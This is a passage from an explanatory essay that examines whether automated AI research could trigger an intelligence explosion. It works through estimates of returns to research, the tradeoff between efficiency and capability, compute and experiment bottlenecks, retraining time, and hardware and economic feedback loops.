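This equation is Korotayev's with almost the same numerator, and it puts the singularity on the day someone writes the list. A scholar who made such a list in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500. The close fit doesn't support the forecast, because the rates on Kurzweil's list span about eight powers of ten, and any list spaced roughly this way would fit almost as well.

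Korotayev finds only a weak match between Modis's and Panov's milestones for the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago. He takes this as evidence that the two worked independently, but it also suggests that the curve hardly depends on which events they chose.

The result also depends on the method. Panov's own calculation put the singularity in 2004, and Kurzweil, who thought the trend was exponential, chose 2045. Korotayev's equation for Kurzweil's list implies about five new milestones between 2000 and the end of 2026, each comparable to the Renaissance or the Industrial Revolution. This prediction is not a useful test because no one specified in advance what counts as a milestone.

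Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion. He interprets the singularity date as a sign of an inflection point, after which development slows, and he thinks the slowdown has already begun, as it did with population. He may be right, but his interpretation depends on the comparison with population. The fitted curves don't support it, because a hyperbola has no inflection point.

### Hanson's growth modes

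*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the history of world output as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the last.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The date for industry looks odd because the model treats the Industrial Revolution as a very gradual transition. When Hanson wrote, the economy was doubling about every 15 years and, in the model, still speeding up. The model's average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The model fits better partly because it has more adjustable numbers.

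If the next growth mode is faster by a factor similar to the earlier ones, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The timing is much less certain. Hanson's dates for the transition ranged from 1976 to 2120, depending on which past mode he used as a guide and how he measured its length, and two of those dates had passed before he published this version. His forecast of the speed also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), an early message to a mailing list, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of the later version, he wrote that history "weakly suggests" doubling times measured in days. Such changes are hard to avoid with only two or three past transitions to learn from.

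Hanson tested his method by fitting it only to figures up to 1900 and predicting growth over the twentieth century. A version with four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode version, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth. This test is better evidence than a close fit to known data, but it provides little evidence about whether another growth mode will follow, because it covers growth within a mode that had already begun.

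Hanson's account fits two centuries of steady American growth more easily than a hyperbola does, and it doesn't require growth to become infinite. However, it doesn't identify a definite cause for the next jump. Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, and mentions computers replacing most human labour as one candidate. He also expects a new mode to exist on a small scale before it affects the whole economy, so an observer could look for a small sector that already grows at the new rate and keeps that pace as it expands.

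### How to judge the next curve

The first thing to check is whether a mechanism explains the trend. In Kremer's model, a larger population speeds up technological progress, and better technology supports a larger population. Researchers can test each of these links separately. Nobody has shown comparable links between the first stone tools, the printing press and the internet, so a curve drawn through such milestones gives no reason to expect the next one to fall on it.

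The next step is to identify which input must keep growing and calculate how much of it the curve requires just before the forecast date. For von Foerster's equation the input was births, and a short calculation showed that the last years required an impossible number of them. For an AI loop, the inputs would include chips, electricity and money.

Finally, checking the growth rate can reveal a deviation from the trend before the total does. World population stayed above von Foerster's curve for thirty years after its growth rate had peaked, so anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the break a generation late. But a falling growth rate doesn't always mean the trend has broken. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity tends to rise by equal amounts rather than equal percentages. The percentage growth rate then falls every year even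 though the underlying process stays the same, so a forecaster who had assumed exponential growth would mistake a poor choice of curve for a slowdown.

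## Estimating whether returns to research are high enough

The loop accelerates if returns to research, *r*, are above 1, meaning that a doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles AI software. It fades if *r* is below 1. Most published estimates are close enough to 1 that people using the same equation still disagree about the outcome.

### From Jones's equation to the threshold

Dividing both sides of Jones's research equation by *A* turns it into a growth rate:

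growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

The exponents represent two things that slow research, λ for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 62%. If β is 0.5, each doubling of the technology level *A* cuts its percentage growth rate by 29% with the same researchers.

Suppose that the number of researchers grows at a steady rate *n* and technology at a steady rate *g*. The top of the fraction then grows at λ × n and the bottom at β × g. For *g* to stay steady the two must cancel, so λ × n = β × g, and

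r = λ / β = g / n

Forecasters can therefore estimate *r* from the history of a field in which people did all the research, by dividing the technology's growth rate by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency improves by 20% a year while research effort grows by 10%, *r* is about 2.

The same ratio determines whether growth accelerates once AI systems do the research. Ord substitutes *C* × *A* for *L* in this case. With compute fixed, growth then accelerates whenever λ is larger than β, that is, when *r* is above 1.

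The length of each doubling follows directly if there is no duplication (λ = 1). One more doubling of *A* requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled, so the time needed changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With *r* = 2, each doubling takes 41% more work than the last but 29% less time. With *r* = 0.7, each takes 2.7 times as much work as the last and 35% more time. For a given *r*, more duplication (a lower λ) brings the ratio of successive doubling times closer to 1, so an explosion builds up more slowly and a fading loop fades more slowly.

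### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The paper estimates that the research needed to keep chips on their doubling schedule rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. It describes this as an 18-fold fall in research productivity, the growth rate that a given amount of research produces.

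That is strong evidence that β is above zero in chip research, but an explosion fails only if β is at least as large as λ. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times while research effort doubled about 4.2 times, which gives an *r* of about 5, far above the threshold. Research productivity falls whenever *A* grows and β is above zero, so it can fall whether *r* is high or low.

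The same caution applies to newer work on AI. According to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model of AI research and concluded that ideas in that field are probably getting harder to find too. This makes an explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find. But nearly everyone who models the loop already assumes that ideas get harder to find, and they disagree about how fast.

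The value of 5 for chips also depends on counting transistors. A more natural unit for AI software is the amount of research labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply.

### Estimates for AI software

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates *r* for software in a scenario where AI systems can do all the work of AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Its main evidence is an analysis of image recognition by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the compute needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. The median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

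Other areas of computing gave a wide spread of central estimates:

| Field | *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these. The chess programs, constraint solvers and linear programming methods in the data don't depend on deep learning. The figure for algorithms in general is very rough, since it comes from dividing a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

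The image-recognition data measure the compute needed to train a system, whereas the loop depends on the compute needed to run one, because that determines how many copies can run on the chips. The difference may not matter much. When OpenAI measured both for image recognition, the compute needed for training halved every 16 months and the compute needed for running halved every 15.

Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate. They think techniques that improve a system after its main training might double *r*, and new capabilities, which efficiency data mostly don't measure, might double it again, so they put *r* at roughly 1 to 4. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 because past software gains came while compute was growing quickly.

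Each adjustment might change *r* by as much as a factor of two, and none comes from a measurement of *r*. The first has some support from the AI company Anthropic, which informally estimated that gains from such techniques were equivalent to tripling training compute every year, about the same as the gains from better training algorithms. No comparable estimate supports the doubling for new capabilities. The final range therefore depends as much on judgement as on data, and it includes values of *r* that would lead to an explosion and values at which the feedback loop would fade. Eth and Davidson still consider an explosion "at least decently likely" if AI can do all the research and nobody intervenes.

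### Why more copies may not be enough

These estimates treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible and divides AI research into many tasks instead.

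In his model, AI can progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is its output per unit of compute on those tasks. The tasks are complements, so a surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. A team that can debug code a thousand times faster gains little if it still has to wait for a person to choose the next experiment.

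If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit the whole. Even with unlimited AI labour on all the other tasks, research output can't exceed

output of the human researchers alone / (human-only share of tasks)^2.56

The exponent depends on how easily one task can substitute for another, and is 2.56 under Tadepalli's central assumption. If AI can do half the tasks, research can go at most about 6 times as fast as it would with people alone, rising to about 370 times if AI can do 90%.

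If only capability improves, AI can do more and more of the research tasks, but the chips still supply the same amount of AI labour. The company spreads that labour over more tasks, and total research effort can never exceed the sum of human and AI labour. With a fixed workforce and ideas getting harder to find, progress slows.

An explosion therefore requires two values of *r* to be above 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the maximum in the formula above doubles. The lower of the two decides whether the loop accelerates.

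### Putting numbers on both conditions

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides one growth rate by another. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and uses staff growth at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, as the measure of research effort. Written as continuous annual rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86:

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks that records which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from time horizons. On METR's tasks, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. He attributes about 46% of this growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, which a software intelligence explosion would have to do without.

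He then converts task length into a share of the work. Among METR's tasks longer than four hours, only about 40% of the human working time that lies beyond any given length lies beyond twice that length. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The parameter for this pattern is 1.31, and his central assumption about how far tasks can replace one another contributes the 0.39:

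capability returns = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45

At this value, a doubling of research effort raises the maximum speed of research about 11-fold.

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from ranges that span the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
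| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the draws. In 37%, only efficiency falls short, in 7% only capability does, and in the remaining 7% both do. The 49% is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to cover the evidence, and other reasonable choices would change it, so he warns against treating it as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

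The capability estimate of 3.45 is less secure than it looks. It relies on only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. The longest took people 18.5 hours, yet the model applies the same pattern to tasks of any length. Including all tasks above one hour would lower the 1.31 to 0.52 and the returns to about 1.4. Assuming instead that tasks can't replace one another at all would lower the returns to about 1.3. Either change alone leaves the returns above the threshold, but together they lower them to about 0.5.

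The objection about the students also partly applies to this model. Within a single task, Tadepalli still treats better work and cheaper work as interchangeable, so an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a more efficient one. Forecasters who expect superhuman research judgement to drive an intelligence explosion would say that he leaves out the most important part. He acknowledges this omission. He also leaves out the compute that experiments need.

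### The rate of efficiency progress

Efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. In the simulations, learning its true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning all five other inputs together. No explosion occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurs in 85% of draws in the fastest fifth.

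Tadepalli's figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Dividing each of them by the same growth in research effort shows how much they disagree:

| Measure of efficiency | Annual growth | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to run open language models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
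| Compute to train image-recognition systems to a fixed accuracy | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The lowest estimate comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without later innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. It is unclear how many of these scale-dependent gains would continue if compute were fixed.

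Tadepalli gives half the weight to the estimate for running costs, because it measures the right thing, and a sixth to each of the others. The method of averaging matters as much as the weights. He had a reason to average the rates directly, because a logarithmic method would have needed a margin of error for the lowest estimate, and none exists. But a geometric mean is also defensible, and with the same weights it would be 0.71 instead of 0.92. *r* would then be 0.83, which puts the central estimate on the other side of the threshold.

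How to measure the growth of research effort is just as much a matter of judgment. Counting research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which grow by only about 23% a year, would put *r* at about 4.4. If experimental compute also counts as research effort, *r* drops to 0.8. Tadepalli prefers to count staff at the leading companies because they do the research in question, though he concedes that his growth rates come from different periods. The training data mostly predate the hiring boom that began in late 2022. If research effort grew more slowly before the boom, dividing by the later growth rate makes *r* too low.

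Falling prices are an imperfect guide to algorithmic progress, though they are easy to look up. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. But this also reflects cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and the use of extra training compute to produce smaller models that cost less to run. A loop with fixed compute couldn't keep benefiting from all of these. After adjusting for hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attributed only about a 3-fold improvement a year to algorithms.

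Tadepalli collects other estimates of *r*, with central values from 0.83 for chess to 1.89 for language models. The estimate for language models, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, is the most favourable to an explosion, with an interval of 1.07 to 3.21. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with an interval that extends down to 0.73. All these estimates rest on the assumption that AI labour will bring the same returns as human labour did, because none of them is based on research done by AI systems.

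### How narrow the margin is

The formula for doubling times shows the effect of a small difference in *r*. Suppose that the first doubling of AI software takes six months, there is no duplication, and *r* stays constant.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Years to 1,000-fold | Years to 1,000,000-fold | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 | 548 | never |
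| 0.99 | 0.7% longer | 5.2 | 10.7 | never |
| 1 | same length | 5.0 | 10.0 | never |
| 1.07 | 4.4% shorter | 4.1 | 6.7 | 11.3 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.65 | 1.71 | 1.71 |

With *r* at 1.07, the waits add up to about 11 years:

6 / (1 − 0.956) ≈ 135 months

With *r* at 2, the successive doubling times add up to about 20 months. Lowering *r* from 1.07 to 1, a cut of only about 6%, removes the infinity. Tadepalli sees an opening for policy here, because in his model a cap that lowered efficiency returns by that much would rule out an explosion, however fast capability improved. But the margin is the difference between efficiency growing 2.51-fold a year and staff growing 2.36-fold, and no one measures either rate that precisely.

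The margin matters much less to anyone living through the early years. Reaching a thousandfold improvement takes about four years at 1.07 and five at 1. At 1.07, the second doubling is only eight days shorter than the first, so nobody could tell the cases apart from one or two doublings. The date of the infinity also depends on the assumption about duplication. If λ were 0.5 and *r* stayed at 1.07, the loop would take 22 years to diverge instead of 11. (All these dates ignore the time that each trip round the loop takes.)

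Tadepalli's 95% interval for efficiency is wide enough to include very different futures. It runs from 0.45, at which a thousandfold improvement would take nearly 1,800 years, to 2.52, at which the equation reaches infinity in a year and a half.

A value below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either, because *r* describes how the pace changes, not how fast it starts. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which a huge AI workforce doubles software efficiency in its first three days and *r* is 0.9. Each later doubling takes 8% longer, but about 30 doublings still fit into the first year, a billionfold improvement. By the end of that year, a doubling takes about a month. The loop would be fading by definition, but progress would still be far faster than today's.

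### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

In September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps improve AI. He also expects fully autonomous self-improvement eventually, but doubts whether even that would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough. If the strength of the loop is proportional to *r*, his estimate implies an *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, well below Tadepalli's 95% interval.

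Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, describes the estimate as a tentative calibration of the loop as measured today. It also reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the chunks of text a language model processes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. These two figures show how such a large gap can arise. A 124-fold rise is almost seven doublings, while a 1.6-fold rise is about two-thirds of one, so each doubling of AI activity went with about a tenth of a doubling in experiments. If research progress responded that weakly to AI labour, an *r* of 1.07 based on human labour would shrink to about 0.1, and the loop would need to be some ten times stronger.

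That comparison has weaknesses. Other factors changed while token use grew, and a lack of chips can limit the number of experiments however much AI labour is available. Counting experiments also misses any improvement in their quality. A team that used AI to pick better experiments could make faster progress while running the same number.

Tadepalli's model can produce a similarly weak response without ruling out an explosion. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and already supplies 100 times as much labour as the human staff. By his formula, doubling the AI labour would raise research output by only about 3%, because people still have to do the other half of the tasks. An explosion becomes possible in his model only if the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking. Naam's figures and Tadepalli's condition could both be right, because the figures describe the response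 at today's level of capability and the condition describes what happens if capability keeps rising at its recent rate.

They do disagree about what happens once AI can do most of the tasks. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Naam also cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues that assumes an even larger effect, in which doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. That implies a λ of about 1.4, although Jones's equation allows at most 1. Naam objects that experiments with large teams of agents show far smaller gains on hard problems, roughly logarithmic or weaker. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds only the same fixed amount. The growth rate in Jones's equation would then be proportional to

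log(C × A) / A^β

which eventually falls towards zero for any β above zero, however small. If Naam is right about the returns to AI labour, an explosion through sheer numbers is impossible even if ideas get harder to find only very slowly.

But Naam's evidence is mostly about teams working on one hard problem, and he agrees that more agents can solve many separate problems faster. Some past gains in AI efficiency came from improvements that separate teams could have pursued in parallel, such as removing duplicated text from training data or better balancing model size against the amount of data. For work like that, the returns might stay close to proportional for a long time. If progress depends on rare conceptual breakthroughs, Naam's curves are the better guide. In the best-known success of a large team, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one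 of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, but as Naam points out, the number of agents doesn't show how much the additional ones contributed.

An AI company could measure the return to AI labour directly by giving the same research programme to teams of, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, with equal compute for experiments, and comparing how much each team improved the efficiency of the next system. Estimates of *r* from human research could then use this measured return instead of an assumed one.

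## Looking for bottlenecks in compute, experiments, chips and time

High returns to research don't produce an explosion if the research also needs something that AI labour can't supply. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks means that a research project can go at most ten times faster if a tenth of the work stays at human speed. If AI does the other nine-tenths *s* times faster,

speed-up = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / *s*)

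The project goes 5.3 times faster with *s* at 10 and 9.9 times faster with *s* at 1,000, so a further hundredfold improvement in the AI less than doubles the overall speed. Research could reach the hundredfold pace set earlier as the threshold for a break in history only if no more than 1% of the work stayed at human speed.

The same arithmetic applies inside AI software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process while another part stays the same. If each part uses half of the compute, cutting the first part's use to zero only halves the total. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall until AI could improve the second part too.

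### How far labour can replace compute

In the project example, the slow step can't be avoided, but researchers can often substitute one input for another. A team short of chips can choose its experiments more carefully, and a team short of people can run many experiments and keep whatever works.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, and a company trying to minimise costs responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour eventually stops helping. At zero, the inputs work only in a fixed ratio, like lorries and drivers.

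The table shows how total research effort responds when labour grows and compute stays fixed, if both inputs start with equal weight.

| Elasticity | Labour doubled | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 | 320,000 | none |

An elasticity below 1 always implies a limit, but the limit can be high. At 0.9 it is 512 times the starting effort. It also depends on the weights. If labour is the scarcer input today, compute deserves less weight, and at an elasticity of 0.8, cutting that weight from a half to a quarter raises the limit from 16 to 256. (The project example follows the same formula, with an elasticity of 0.5 and a weight of 10% on the slow steps.)

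### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each one they estimated the number of staff *H*, the average wage *w*, the amount of research compute *K* and its rental price *p*. A company that minimises its costs buys more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, and the strength of its response reveals the elasticity σ (sigma):

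ln(*K* / *H*) = σ × ln(*w* / *p*) + constant

Counting compute in raw calculations gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Counting it in experiments close to the size of a company's largest systems gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

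Both estimates describe the same history, in which companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute, but they measure the price of compute differently. One uses the price of a calculation, which fell sharply relative to wages. On that measure, companies shifted towards the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if compute could easily replace researchers. The other uses the price of an experiment near the size of the largest systems, which rose relative to wages because those systems grew faster than calculations got cheaper. If that is the right price, companies spent more and more on an input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

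The two elasticities lead to different conditions for an explosion through software alone. If the elasticity is above 1, *r* must exceed 1. At exactly 1, only labour's share of research effort feeds back, so with equal weights *r* would have to exceed 2. Below 1, each percentage improvement in the algorithms would have to get easier to find as they improve. If they did get easier, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. These are conditions for growth without limit. At an elasticity of 0.9, research effort could still rise several hundredfold before levelling off.

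Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices a different way lowers the first estimate to 0.89, which is on the complements side of the threshold, although the margin of error includes 1.

The second estimate has a deeper problem, which is that its data can't show how companies respond when they can run more or fewer near-frontier experiments. For lack of data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was one third of training compute at every company in every year, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. The ratio is also in doubt for 2024, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*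 cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors of that later paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive. Newer modelling hasn't settled the question either. Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute, and he took his central value for the elasticity between research tasks, 0.61, from a model of automation across the economy.

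### Why the size of experiments matters

A training method that improves a small network may do nothing for a large one, so researchers want to test it near the size of the system they plan to build. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company whose research compute is a third of its training compute doesn't have enough for one full-size experiment. It could instead run 333 tests at a thousandth of full size, if tests that small are informative enough.

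Better algorithms don't automatically increase that number. They reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but the company also uses them to build a more capable system on the same chips, and the experiments have to grow to match that system. In the model, the two effects cancel exactly. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts the need for such experiments among the strongest objections to an explosion through software alone.

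Eth and Davidson of Forethought reply that if better algorithms let researchers train a system like OpenAI's GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This helps only if such experiments remain informative. Eth and Davidson concede in a footnote that the experiments might be too small, since researchers working on a hypothetical GPT-12 might have to run tests the size of a GPT-10.

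Their better evidence is that OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This shows that researchers can predict some results of scaling up a known method, but it is weaker evidence that small tests can identify which new methods will work at full size. In the model, a constant ability to extrapolate also wouldn't change the conditions for an explosion, because it multiplies the number of useful experiments only once. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Eth and Davidson think this is possible, because abundant AI labour could remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear and analyse every result in depth. Research could also shift towards methods that need few large experiments, such as better prompts.

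A fixed supply of chips could limit progress even if testing were free. As companies gained compute, researchers could look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, and the easiest discoveries at each scale were still there to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the danger with an extreme case:

capability = min(efficiency, training compute) × training compute

If training compute stays at 100 units, capability rises with efficiency up to 10,000 and then stops, no matter how many better algorithms the AI researchers find. Actual progress probably won't stop so abruptly, but most of the training gains that Gundlach and colleagues traced depended on scale, so some version of this limit is plausible.

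### The time it takes to train a new system

Even with enough chips for experiments, the research workforce improves only when a company deploys a better system. According to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), training a leading system took about three months as of March 2025, and successive leading systems were roughly one or two years apart.

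Training runs can get shorter as algorithms improve. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed for a given level of ability, a company can build a more capable system in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. It can also do some of both. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company with a 30-fold gain in efficiency could make its training run three times shorter and still use ten times as much effective compute. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, all the runs together take 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, the total is eight months.

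Forethought calculates how much the acceleration slows if some efficiency gains go towards shorter training runs. On its central assumptions, AI software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which corresponds to an *r* of 1.25 if no effort is duplicated. Halving the training time as well takes a sixth doubling, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a very fast explosion, where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, the extra doubling makes the acceleration take twice as long.

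A spreadsheet model gives a much longer delay. The model starts when AI takes over all AI research and software is doubling about once a month, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Months to infinity, no retraining | With a 30-day first run | With a 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

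The delays differ because the simple calculation assumes that companies have already shortened their training runs by the time AI takes over the research, while the spreadsheet starts with runs of a fixed length. If automation comes gradually, the simple calculation is the better guide. The spreadsheet also exaggerates how much waiting for training runs slows progress, because it moves half of the compute from research to retraining, which would slow progress even if training were instant.

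Both calculations assume that companies can keep shortening their training runs. If they can't, the delay could be much longer, and a minimum generation time would rule out infinite growth. But much can improve without full retraining. A company can give an existing system better prompts and tools, adjust it with a short round of extra training, or run it with less precise numbers so that more copies fit on the same chips. The "no retraining" column shows what happens if these gains are enough by themselves. Ord expects them to run out, so they are more likely to shorten the wait between systems than to make new systems unnecessary.

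Research takes time too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* is about limits on how much research can run in parallel. If a project needs ten experiments of a week each, and each result determines what to test next, the project takes at least ten weeks however many researchers work on it, though more chips might shorten each experiment.

New systems also need training data. AI companies now get much of their best data from people, for example by paying experts to show how they solve a problem. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* acknowledges that this source runs out once AI surpasses human experts, and that AI systems would then have to produce better data than any that exists. It predicts that this will slow an explosion but not stop it, because training by trial and error already produces some data better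 than humans can. This argument is most convincing for tasks where a computer can check the answer.

### When the chips can multiply too

Fixed hardware is a reasonable assumption for a few months but a poor one for several years. If the number of chips keeps growing, a software loop with *r* below 1 no longer fades. When AI does all the research and experiments aren't a bottleneck, it settles at a steady rate:

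growth rate of efficiency = growth rate of compute × *r* / (1 − *r*)

If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and *r* is 0.7, efficiency would grow about 16-fold a year, roughly three times Tadepalli's estimate of its current growth rate. This growth is fast but steady, and far below a hundredfold. When *r* is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if the growth of compute also accelerates, which requires a feedback loop through hardware.

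The first such loop runs through chip design. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, but AI could now take over a growing share of the work. Past returns on hardware research favour the hypothesis. Eth and Davidson cite earlier estimates by Davidson that the price of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending over the long run, and about five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. Those figures may be too high, because they include savings that came from larger factories and more experienced workers rather than from research. Much of the spending also went on expensive experiments, so more AI labour alone might not achieve the same returns.

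The second hardware loop is in production, where AI helps build chip factories, the machines inside them and power stations. A new chip design usually takes more than a year to reach production, and a new factory takes several years to build. So even if these loops are strong, they could be too slow to matter in the first year of an explosion.

An even wider feedback loop includes the economy. Better AI raises output or company revenue, which pays for more chips, data and research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this loop together with research sectors that benefit from one another's discoveries. They find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software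 research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change that result as long as AI automates more tasks quickly enough.

Feedback loops that would each fade alone can sustain one another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models three loops, one through software, one through training compute and data, and one through research compute. Growth accelerates if their strengths add up to more than 1. With hypothetical strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, no loop is strong enough alone, but the total is 1.1. Finding that *r* for software is below 1 therefore rules out only the fastest kind of explosion.

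The main weakness of that version is its assumption that doubling output also doubles the rate at which companies add computing capacity. If chip factories are full or a data centre can't get electricity, extra money mostly raises prices, and the loop is weaker than in the model.

### Chips, electricity and money in 2026

The world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The compute used for leading training runs has grown faster, by four to five times a year since 2010. It can't outgrow total capacity indefinitely, because each run would take up a growing share of the world's chips.

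Another five years of growth at the current rate would multiply computing capacity by about 390. Even if the price of capacity fell by 30% every year, annual spending on it would have to grow about 66-fold. The economist Basil Halperin calls this problem running "out of GDP", because investment in AI can't keep growing much faster than the economy unless AI makes the economy grow much faster too.

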